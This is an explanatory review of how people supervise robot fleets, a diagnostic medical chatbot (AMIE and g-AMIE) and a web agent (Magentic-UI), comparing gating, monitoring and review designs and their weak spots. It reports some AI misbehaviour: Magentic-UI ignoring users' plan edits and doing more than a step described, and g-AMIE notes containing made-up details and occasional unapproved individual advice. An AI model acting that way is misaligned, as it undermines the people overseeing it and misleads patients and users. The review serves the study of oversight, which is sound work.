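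| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

With the share set to 1%, the person was in control for 42% of the steps, because the setting limits how often the robot calls for help, not how long each call lasts. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the person less than SafeDAgger only if a switch counted as more than about ten steps. LazyDAgger burdened the person less than ThriftyDAgger however many steps a switch counted as, but its robot learned less. ThriftyDAgger also collected more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger, which probably explains part of its higher success rate.

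### Ten people, three robots and a card game

In the user study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between the robots' calls for help, they played a memory game, turning over cards to find pairs, which stood in for other work that needs concentration. A chime announced each call, and robots that called at the same time waited in a queue. In the human-gated condition, participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game, and chose when to step in.

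| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tasks the robots finished | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average steps a robot stood idle | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of the session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

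With ThriftyDAgger, the robots finished 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs in the game. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with human gating and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to follow three robots at once under human gating, and SafeDAgger called them so often that they had little time for the game. The human-gated sessions lasted longer partly because the computer had to draw all three robots.

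Even with ThriftyDAgger, people steered for 58% of the session. At that rate, about five robots would take up all of one person's time. One person should be able to supervise more robots as the robots improve, but the study covered only robots near the start of their training.

### Fleet-DAgger: assigning people to robots

If more robots call than there are people, someone has to decide who gets help first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque and colleagues study fleets in which all the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one of them trains them all. At every step, a *priority score* ranks the robots:

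1. A supervisor who has just started helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which was five steps in the simulations.
2. After that, the supervisor stays only if the robot is still a high priority.
3. Each free supervisor goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The team's own score, C.U.R., gives top priority to robots that have failed and need a physical reset, then to robots whose policy copies disagree, then to robots likely to fail soon. Suppose two supervisors face five robots. Robot A has fallen over, B and C are uncertain (B more so), D is likely to fall, and E is fine. The supervisors go to A and B, while C and D wait. In an opening period, however, C.U.R. ignores fallen robots, so the supervisors would go to B and C. It does this because a robot with a poor policy will soon fall again, so it is better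 to use the time for steering, which teaches the whole fleet something.

#### Return on human effort

To compare such rules, the team proposes a measure called *return on human effort*. For M supervisors and N robots it is

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Each finished task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors finish 600 tasks using 20,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 600 / 201 = 0.30. With half the help, it would be 0.59. The return can be misleadingly high when a system requests very little help. In one test, a rule based only on uncertainty scored very well early on, though its robots had finished very few tasks.

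#### A hundred simulated robots

In the main experiments, 10 supervisors, simulated by trained programs, oversaw 100 simulated robots for 10,000 steps. C.U.R. had the highest return in all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of another rule, and its robots finished the most tasks during training. The team then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors could reset robots but not steer them. The table shows how many tasks the fleet finished.

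| Task | Demonstrations only | Help at random | Help where copies disagree | C.U.R. | Supervisor program controls every robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0 | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 33 | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Handling a cube | 70 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

The random rule used about as much human time as C.U.R., came close to it on two-legged walking, and beat it on the cube. Getting enough help therefore seems to matter at least as much for learning as which robot gets it.

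The team also varied the number of supervisors. With one person for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the person could reset them. Adding supervisors improved results, but 25 and 50 supervisors did about equally well, and ten gave the highest return on both walking tasks.

#### Four real arms

Two of the researchers then supervised four real arms that pushed a block to a target, with three runs of 250 steps per rule. C.U.R. did only slightly better than the other rules. One reason the margin was small is that a person may push a block from either of two sides, so the policy copies disagree even where either side would work, and the robot gets help it doesn't need. Fleet-DAgger also assumes that all supervisors act alike, so it can't handle supervisors who want different results.

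### Learning when to yield

Random help has done well in more than one test. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark for a problem they call learning to yield and request control. At each step, a novice agent decides whether to act itself or let an expert act. The novice has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are unfamiliar and it has not interacted with the expert before. Its skill at the task stays fixed, so the expert's actions help it at the time but it doesn't learn from them.

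Each step of expert control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the average reward per action. If an action earns 0.1 on average and α is 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.05. With α at 1, an agent that always leaves the work to the expert ends up with a reward of about zero. The score combines results over several values of α.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. None was best in more than 3 environments. Handing over to the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the real expert and the test conditions did much better than the available methods, so there is a lot left to learn about when to ask. The experts were programs and the penalty for asking for help never changed, whereas a busy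 person's time is worth more at some moments than at others.

### Recent ways to stretch a supervisor

#### Detecting failure and queuing for help

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets robots work in parallel and call for help when a detector finds that a run has drifted too far from every recorded demonstration. The calls join a queue, and the earliest goes to a free operator. If a robot has, say, knocked over a cup of marbles, it first moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. The detector was nearly 95% accurate on four real tasks. Yu and colleagues report that, after several rounds of work and retraining, the system had more than four times the success rate of earlier methods that needed full-time watching, and less than half the intervention rate. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) takes a similar approach, but its robots call for help when a general model of task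 progress indicates that they have stopped making progress.

#### Calling only when help will help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that a robot may need help when a person can't do much for it. Their rule for when to call a person learns from 134 simulated explorations to predict both how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would add. In training, the rule gains reward when a call leads to progress and loses reward when a call needed no response. Only this rule is trained, so the robot's navigation stays the same, and the robot follows the route points people give it.

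Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while they checked photographs of objects it had found. Each had three ten-minute sessions, in random order.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule (robot stuck or slow) | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
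| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule covered more ground with fewer alerts and a lower workload. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three conditions. Most participants were novices.

#### Dividing the work between two people

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026), two people supervise twelve real robot arms. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their scenes and presses a key when one is about to fail. A teleoperator in a virtual-reality headset then takes over that robot without having to get up. Learning to steer the robots well takes weeks or months, but only the teleoperator needs that training. The floor operator's key presses are also used to train a model that predicts when a takeover is needed.

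After one or two rounds of retraining, the arms succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on four laboratory tasks. On the refrigerator task, they went from 10 successes an hour to 19 and then 42. The first round raised their success rate but made them slower, because they still made mistakes but had learned to recover from them. The comparisons all used the same two-person arrangement, so they don't show how much the division of roles contributed. HELP still depends on a person watching the robots, as does the 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where operators decide when to take over.

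#### Less steering, the same watching

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much a person has to steer, much like the software that replaces the operator's corrections on a single arm. A person demonstrates the task once. A program then finds the objects in each new scene, adapts the recorded path to them and supplies most of the remaining demonstrations. During practice, the program and the learning policy take turns steering in short bursts. Away from objects, the program's share of the steering falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth. Close to an object, where mistakes are likely, the program always steers. The person steps in only when the task is about to fail.

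With Easy-IIL, people steered nine to ten times less than with standard methods, and the trained policies' success rates were within four percentage points on average. Workload scores across the four tasks fell from 57–82 to 25–38. With 80 demonstrations instead of 30, the policy also outperformed the program it learned from. But a person still has to watch every run, so Easy-IIL alone wouldn't let one person look after ten robots. Zhang and colleagues present it as a complement to methods in which the robot requests help.

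### What agent gating gives up

#### The robot that doesn't call

An agent-gated robot that is confidently wrong carries on without asking for help, even when a human supervisor could notice the mistake. ThriftyDAgger's novelty score has the same weakness as the dialogue agent's certainty, because the five policies it compares are trained on overlapping data and can all make the same mistake. The risk score depends on the successes and failures in its training data, so it may miss a new kind of failure.

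In tests of the ring task with a person on call, the full ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. It succeeded in only 12 without the novelty score, and LazyDAgger succeeded in 11. Help was available in every attempt, so the robot probably called too late or not at all in at least some of the failures.

Danesh and colleagues found that in 15 of their 19 environments, a rule for yielding control worked better when it was given raw observations than when it was given only the novice's internal signals. They conclude that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire easily readable information about its own uncertainty.

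Even a good failure detector misses some failures in a large fleet. Suppose a fleet makes 300 attempts a day, 60 of them fail, and the detector catches 95% of the failures. The supervisor is then not called for three failures a day, which may be acceptable for folding towels but not for driving.

#### The person who hasn't been watching

A supervisor who has been doing something else needs time to work out what the robot is doing and what went wrong before helping. Several of these experiments leave that time out. Fleet-DAgger assumes that people know each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. In ThriftyDAgger's simulator, time stops until the person presses a key, which helps compare policies fairly but does not show how long a real robot would have waited.

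Jiang and colleagues report recovery times of 11 to 14 seconds, the closest measurement here of how long a person takes to understand a robot's situation. These times also include the person's reaction, the choice of a route and the robot's return to useful exploration. If the person attended to the robot throughout each recovery, 10.7 alerts of 11 seconds each would take up about a fifth of a ten-minute session for one robot.

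Participants in that study found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the photographs, and said the alerts helped most when they were absorbed in the other task. They also relied on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or returning to areas it had already covered. Fewer alerts leave more time for other work, but the person may know less about the robot when the next one comes. HELP's floor operator avoids this problem by staying among the robots and learning where the policy tends to fail, but this takes one person's full attention for every twelve arms.

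## Physicians supervising a diagnostic chatbot

A supervisor can often stop a robot arm before it breaks something, but a chatbot harms patients later, through what they do or fail to do after reading its messages. Google has tried two ways for physicians to supervise AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a large language model system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In the first, a physician watches each conversation live and can stop it. In the second, AMIE withholds its conclusions from the patient until a physician has checked them. Neither version learned from its supervisors during the studies, so a correction helped only the patient in that conversation.

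### Watching live in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live supervision between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent care visit for a new, non-emergency problem chatted with the chatbot AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer up to five days before the appointment.

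AMIE first asked about the main complaint and the patient's history. It then asked questions to test its leading explanations, presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit, and answered the patient's questions until there were no more. Throughout the chat it kept a private record of the information it had gathered, the questions it still needed to ask, and its *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Staff sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

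Seven physicians, all certified in internal medicine, shared the supervising. The supervisor joined the patient on a video call, watched the chat through the patient's shared screen and stayed out of sight once it began. Their training gave them four reasons to stop a chat:

1. immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
2. significant distress in the patient caused by talking to the AI;
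3. anything in the conversation that the supervisor thought could lead to clinical harm;
4. a request from the patient to end the session.

Brodeur and colleagues kept these criteria broad on purpose, and the third leaves most of the decision to the physician's judgement.

After the chat, the supervising physician debriefed the patient on the same call, addressing any worries, clearing up confusing points and correcting AMIE's mistakes. The arrangement is human-gated, like a safety driver's, but the correction went to the user instead of the agent. The physician read each reply on the patient's screen at the same time as the patient, and so could end a conversation early or correct it afterwards, but could not keep the patient from reading a bad reply.

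### What zero stops can and cannot show

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 completed chats. On three occasions they spoke to the patient during the chat or at its end. One physician asked more about the symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained which changes would require emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

Some independent evidence suggests that the supervisors did not let dangerous chats continue. Eight internists rated the transcripts, three to each case, and none rated a chat they had supervised. The median rating for protecting the patient's welfare was favourable in 97 of 98 cases and neutral in the other. The analysis covers 98 cases because two patients missed their appointments. However, the raters were grading quality and did not say whether they would have stopped the chat.

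A hundred chats are too few to measure a rare event. If one chat in a hundred needed a stop, 100 chats would still pass without one 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. At a rate of 3% the chance falls to about 5%, so having no stops in 100 chats rules out only rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be about 44 stops. After 50 chats, the team also replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Fifty chats without a stop rule out only rates above about 6% for each version.

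The three remarks are probably a better measure of how often a physician had something to add, but three in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The patients were also easier to look after than the clinic's usual ones. Staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Participants had to own a suitable computer, and they were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients overall, more than half of whom were over 60. The screening still missed two people. During the chat, one raised a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern that didn't match the reason on their booking, and both left the study. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would also see patients with such concerns.

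No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send such a patient there, or whether a supervisor would notice if it didn't. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can change a language model's answers.

### How good the diagnoses and plans were

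Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses. Two of them then compared it with the list. The final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and at the top in 55 (56%).

For 52 of these patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was based on a clinician's judgement. The clinician at the visit had often read AMIE's list first, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant.

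AMIE also wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient. The researchers stored these plans without showing them to the patient or the clinician. Raters compared them with the clinicians' own plans, after software had rewritten both in the same format to hide who wrote them.

| Cases out of 98 with the top rating | AMIE | Treating clinician | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
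| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Appropriateness of plan | 64 | 74 | No |
| Safety of plan | 86 | 87 | No |
| Practicality of plan | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 66 | 86 | Yes |

The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many also had AMIE's transcript. Safety ratings did not differ significantly, but with 98 cases this does not prove that the plans were equally safe. Raters judged two of AMIE's plans unfavourably on safety and none of the clinicians'. The live supervisors could not have caught those two because they supervised only the chat, which did not include the plans.

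Agent gating, in which AMIE would call a physician when it was unsure, looks unpromising on this evidence. AMIE's stated confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its leading diagnosis was right, and Brodeur and colleagues found no link between its confidence and accuracy.

### What watching cost

Live supervision takes at least as long as the chat. If connecting the patient takes 5 minutes, the chat 25, and the debrief and a short form 5, each patient would take 35 minutes of a physician's time, and 100 patients would take about 58 hours. This is a rough estimate based on assumed durations. A 15-minute chat would reduce the time per patient to 25 minutes, and a 45-minute chat would raise it to 55.

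Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They said they mostly observed once a chat was under way, but getting started was often laborious, and some patients needed help logging in, using microphones and sharing their screens. Older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had more medical history to report.

This time was in addition to the ordinary visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output beforehand. In 33 of the other 44, they called it helpful for preparing, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some clinicians disliked receiving the transcript outside their usual preparation time because they had to review the same patient more than once.

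The study had no plan to reduce supervision over time, and a physician watched every patient. A clinic would need much more evidence before withdrawing the supervisor. To rule out a stop rate above one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 consecutive chats without a stop, which would take 1,750 hours of physicians' time at 35 minutes each. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem with their Atari agents, because the rarer a catastrophe became, the longer a person had to watch to see one.

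### g-AMIE: sign-off after the conversation

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, separate the interview from the advice. Their version, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, may ask questions but may not give *individualized medical advice*, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation fitted to the particular patient. A case goes through these steps:

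1. g-AMIE takes a broad history, asks questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses, and then summarises what it has heard so that the patient can correct it.
2. Before each reply goes out, a second program, the guardrail agent, checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.
3. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a *SOAP note*, a standard form of medical record. Its four parts cover what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient.
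4. A physician opens the case in the *clinician cockpit*, a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit everything except the transcript.
5. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

The physician must approve what the chatbot proposes and can reject or replace it, much like the maths tutors who checked a language model's drafts. The tutors had to approve every message while the pupil waited, but a physician using the cockpit makes one decision per patient and can make it hours later.

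### Sixty simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors who played patients in 60 scripted cases. Half the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. An actor played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians worked by text chat, withheld advice, and wrote a note and a message.

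Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. Nineteen others rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (judged by a program) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
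| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for the whole case after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, but the format suited it. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell patients what they think, and here they had to hold back without any training in doing so. Vedadi and colleagues say that the results probably underestimate the clinicians and shouldn't serve as a comparison of their abilities in ordinary practice.

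### What the physicians changed

The reviewing physicians overruled g-AMIE outright in four of the 60 cases, asking for a consultation instead of approving its message. Edits were much more common. Across all three groups, the physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. For g-AMIE's notes, the share was highest for the plan, at 50%. The physicians saw no clinically significant reason to change g-AMIE's message to the patient in 55% of cases.

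These edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Raters compared each of its lists before and after review and found it better in 4 cases, worse in 13 and equally good in the other 43. Edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and about 17% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. Vedadi and colleagues point out that part of this difference may be regression to the mean, because a list that starts out good has more room to get worse. In the plans, the edits improved follow-up arrangements but made the choice of tests worse.

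Some edits had aims that the ratings did not measure. The physicians shortened g-AMIE's long notes, added safety advice and adjusted the wording for other clinicians or for billing. They also did not know which clinic the imaginary patient attended or which tests the clinic could offer.

#### Did they rely on it too much?

The study did not measure over-reliance directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The physicians approved the same share of messages from g-AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first much more often. Approval is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Independent raters also thought that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The plans missed several escalations, such as referral for urgent hospital care, even though adding escalations was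 among the physicians' most common edits.

But the physicians seem to have read g-AMIE's notes carefully. They rewrote a great deal, and a closer look at their edits found that they consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up. Its notes contained such errors about as often as the human clinicians' notes did. In one note, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The physicians' careful reading still did not reliably improve the result. They might read less carefully after hundreds of acceptable notes, since people who approve nearly everything can stop checking.

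#### Time and effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. If the consultation took 25 minutes, the review would take about 15. The comparison is approximate because the times come from separate experiments. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

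In interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians said editing was mentally demanding because each note had to serve several readers. They could only approve the message or ask for a consultation, and they wanted other options, such as ordering a test, telephoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

### Live against asynchronous oversight

The two designs protect against different failures. The times in the last row assume the same 25 minutes for a chat or text consultation.

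| | Live supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient reads before a physician has checked it | Everything, including possible diagnoses | Questions and general replies, if the guardrail works |
| What the physician can prevent | The rest of a bad conversation, and a false belief that outlasts it | A wrong diagnosis or plan reaching the patient |
| What the physician can't prevent | The patient reading a bad reply | Harm that happens before the review |
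| When the physician has to be there | Throughout the chat | Any time afterwards |
| Estimated physician time per patient | 35 minutes | 15 minutes |

If a patient describes chest pain that spreads to the arm, a live supervisor can speak up within seconds. With g-AMIE, the physician learns of it only on opening the case, possibly hours later. g-AMIE may not give individual advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define to include referrals and other steps fitted to the patient, so it seems barred from telling this patient to go to hospital. A real service would need an exception for emergencies or an alarm that reaches a physician at once.

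Live supervision also makes it easier to ask questions the chatbot missed. g-AMIE asked about fewer than two-thirds of the warning signs listed for each case, and its reviewers could get the missing information only by requesting another consultation. In Boston, a supervisor asked the patient about the symptoms during the call.

Reviewing afterwards is better at stopping wrong conclusions, because the patient doesn't receive a diagnosis until a physician has approved it. But it relies on a program to withhold diagnoses and individual advice during the chat. Raters thought that g-AMIE might have given individual advice in 6 of the 60 interviews, though none of these cases was definite. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. A physician wouldn't have seen such a remark until after the chat.

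Reviewing also fits a physician's day more easily. Cases can wait in a queue, and a physician can work through several in a row, whereas a live supervisor has to keep an appointment with each patient. Patients might be able to use a phone, too, because they wouldn't have to share a screen. About 7% of those who started the Boston study could not complete it because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol.

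### How far the physicians agreed

One physician supervised each chat in Boston, so the study can't show whether a second physician would have stopped the same conversations. Three raters judged each case afterwards, but the published results use the middle of the three ratings, so readers can't see how far apart the ratings were.

The g-AMIE study hints at how much experienced physicians differ. Its reviewers and raters each had a median of 12 years in practice, yet the raters disapproved of the reviewers' editing in more than 40% of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from different assumptions about what a note is for.

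Even the rule against individual advice was hard to apply consistently. Three medical students labelled 1,309 of AMIE's turns from 100 earlier conversations and agreed 80% of the time. In the main study, a single rater per interview judged whether g-AMIE had followed the rule.

The highest figures come from a different test of AMIE, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), which had actors play patients over several visits. Three specialist physicians rated AMIE and a primary care physician on each case. The researchers then measured how often the specialists agreed on one question: was AMIE at least as good as the physician? Their measure, Randolph's kappa, is 0 for the agreement that coin tosses would produce and 1 for complete agreement. With two possible answers it is

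κ = 2P − 1

where P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Across 46 aspects of care, κ ranged from 0.67 to 1.00, so pairs of specialists agreed between about 84% and 100% of the time. For whether the list of diagnoses was appropriate, κ was 0.75, or 87.5% agreement.

These figures probably overstate how much the specialists agreed about individual cases. They usually answered "at least as good", which combines ties with wins for AMIE. If two specialists each gave that answer in a random 95% of cases, without looking at any of them, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and κ would be 0.81. The statistic does show that the specialists shared an overall view of AMIE, but it is much weaker evidence that two physicians would object to the same sentence in the same chat, which matters more for supervision.

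Neither AMIE study needed a method for settling disputes, because one physician's decision was final for each patient. A clinic with several supervisors would need such a method, or its patients would get different treatment depending on who was on duty.

### How clinicians shaped AMIE beforehand

In the Boston study, the physicians' corrections went to patients, and AMIE's parameters stayed the same. The team paused after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts but did not change the protocol. The only change to the system was a switch to a faster model. In the g-AMIE study, physicians did their reviews after the interviews, and their edits changed the notes and messages but did not train the system.

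Clinicians did influence both systems earlier. The developers of the Boston version repeatedly revised its prompts and interview phases, using extensive feedback from clinical experts and practice conversations with simulated patients. They gave its general-purpose model no additional specialised medical training. The prompts work like the "teach" stage in Sheridan's account of supervisory control, since they give the system instructions without altering its parameters.

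The prompt for g-AMIE's guardrail agent contains a definition of individual advice and 11 of the turns the medical students labelled as examples. On the remaining turns, the agent matched the final labels about 96% of the time. Those labels came from the two students who agreed most closely, which made the labels more consistent but left out the third student's view of the unclear cases. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the cockpit. After an interview, each spent 20 minutes drawing the screen they would want, and all ten preferred the SOAP format.

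The version in the disease management study did learn from clinicians. Its developers trained a reward model partly on 470 comparisons in which clinical experts chose the better of two replies, and on 1,573 cardiology and breast cancer cases in which the developers treated an expert's answer as better than AMIE's by default. Other comparisons came from a language model. AMIE then learned by reinforcement to produce replies that the reward model scored highly, much as DeepMind's household agent had. This was goal refinement, because the clinicians' preferences defined AMIE's objective. But this training took place before AMIE met its test patients, so none of the three studies shows how a chatbot would change if it learned from the physicians who supervised it at work.

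### Other supervised medical chatbots

Several medical chatbots already work with closer or looser supervision than AMIE. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, whose level of supervision falls between their own design and the Boston one. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. At the end, the physician reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. A patient may act on a bad reply before the rating arrives, but the wait is short. Like the Boston clinic, Mo excludes high-risk conversations.

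The mental health chatbot Therabot has similar monitoring, and staff contact patients after an inappropriate response or a safety concern. Brodeur and colleagues report that evaluations of Mo and Therabot also found few safety interventions. K Health, a virtual clinic, works more like g-AMIE. Its chatbot takes the first history and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a clinician then reviews the transcript, talks to the patient and decides on any prescription.

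ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. When it can't answer a question, it passes the question to several nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Their answers improve its knowledge base, so the guidance is available the next time someone asks. Because the chatbot itself selects which questions to pass on, the nurse-midwives don't catch wrong answers that it gives confidently.

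Brodeur and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of patient-facing chatbots with contrasting results. In a randomised trial published in January, patients gave their history to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The consultations became more efficient and patients felt that their care was better coordinated. Brodeur and colleagues take a test of ChatGPT Health, published in February, as a sign that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgent a patient's condition is. The Boston study's screening excluded this situation.

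The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary visit. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, a March 2026 summary for Google, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say that larger, controlled studies will follow. A trial that assigned some patients to live supervision and others to physician review afterwards could also measure how much the extra physician time improves safety.

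## Steering software agents at the planning stage

AMIE's physicians supervised on behalf of patients, but when a language-model agent browses the web or writes code, the person who asked for the work usually supervises it. The early steps are the first minutes of a task, before the agent has opened a page or changed a file. A sentence from the user at that point can correct a misunderstanding that might otherwise waste hours of work.

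Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that puts much of the supervision into those minutes. One program, the Orchestrator, directs others that browse the web, run code and handle files. A task goes through these steps:

1. The user types a request. If it looks unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. The Orchestrator drafts a plan, a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, and nothing starts until the user accepts it. The researchers call this *co-planning*.
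3. While the agent works, the user can pause it, send a correction or take over its browser. A new plan needs the user's approval again.
4. If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user for help.
5. Before each action, an *action guard* checks for lasting consequences. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.
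6. The user checks the result and can have the system turn the record of the task into a saved plan for reuse.

The supervisor can intervene at step 3 and use a veto at step 5. Like a demonstration, co-planning comes before both, but in co-planning the supervisor describes the task instead of doing it.

### Guidance as text

The request, the edited plan and any later messages are added to the language model's prompt, and the model's parameters do not change. How readily the agent asks for help depends on a short paragraph in the prompt instructing the Orchestrator to try the other programs before turning to the user. The developers chose that wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

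The user can read, change or delete the plan, but the model may not follow it. In a study with 12 users, three found that the system had not incorporated their changes to the plan. The developers also often saw the agent do more within a step than the step described.

Editing a plan is goal refinement because the plan determines what counts as success. The Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and gives its final answer after the last one, rather than maximising a reward, so changing the plan changes what it must complete before it finishes. In Mozannar and colleagues' example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. Changing the website in the plan also rules out a charger from another firm, which the first plan would have accepted.

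#### Making a vague request precise

Participants in the user study asked the agent how much a family of two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with day tickets for four visits. The request sounds exact, but the agent assumed for one participant that the family lived outside Washington State. Another noticed that it was taking prices from an unofficial website. A draft plan and an edited one might look like this:

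| Draft plan | After the user's edits |
|---|---|
| Find the price of day tickets | Find the price of day tickets for Washington residents, on the aquarium's own website |
| Find the price of annual passes | Find the cheapest annual pass that covers two adults and a five-year-old, on the same website |
| Calculate the saving over four visits | Calculate the saving over four visits, and list any assumptions |

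Suppose that non-residents pay $40 per adult and $30 per child, residents pay $30 and $20, the two-year-old gets in free, and the passes cost $360 in total. Four visits cost 4 × $110 = $440 at the non-resident prices, so the passes save $80. At the resident prices, four visits cost 4 × $80 = $320, so the passes cost $40 more than tickets. An agent that assumed the wrong prices could therefore give this family the wrong advice even if its arithmetic were correct.

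### Tests with a simulated helper

The researchers measured the value of help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, calculations and reading files. The agent ran on the language model GPT-4o. A second language model simulated the user, commenting on plans and answering requests for help.

| Helper | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help | Requests on each of those questions |
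|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a person's written solution | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

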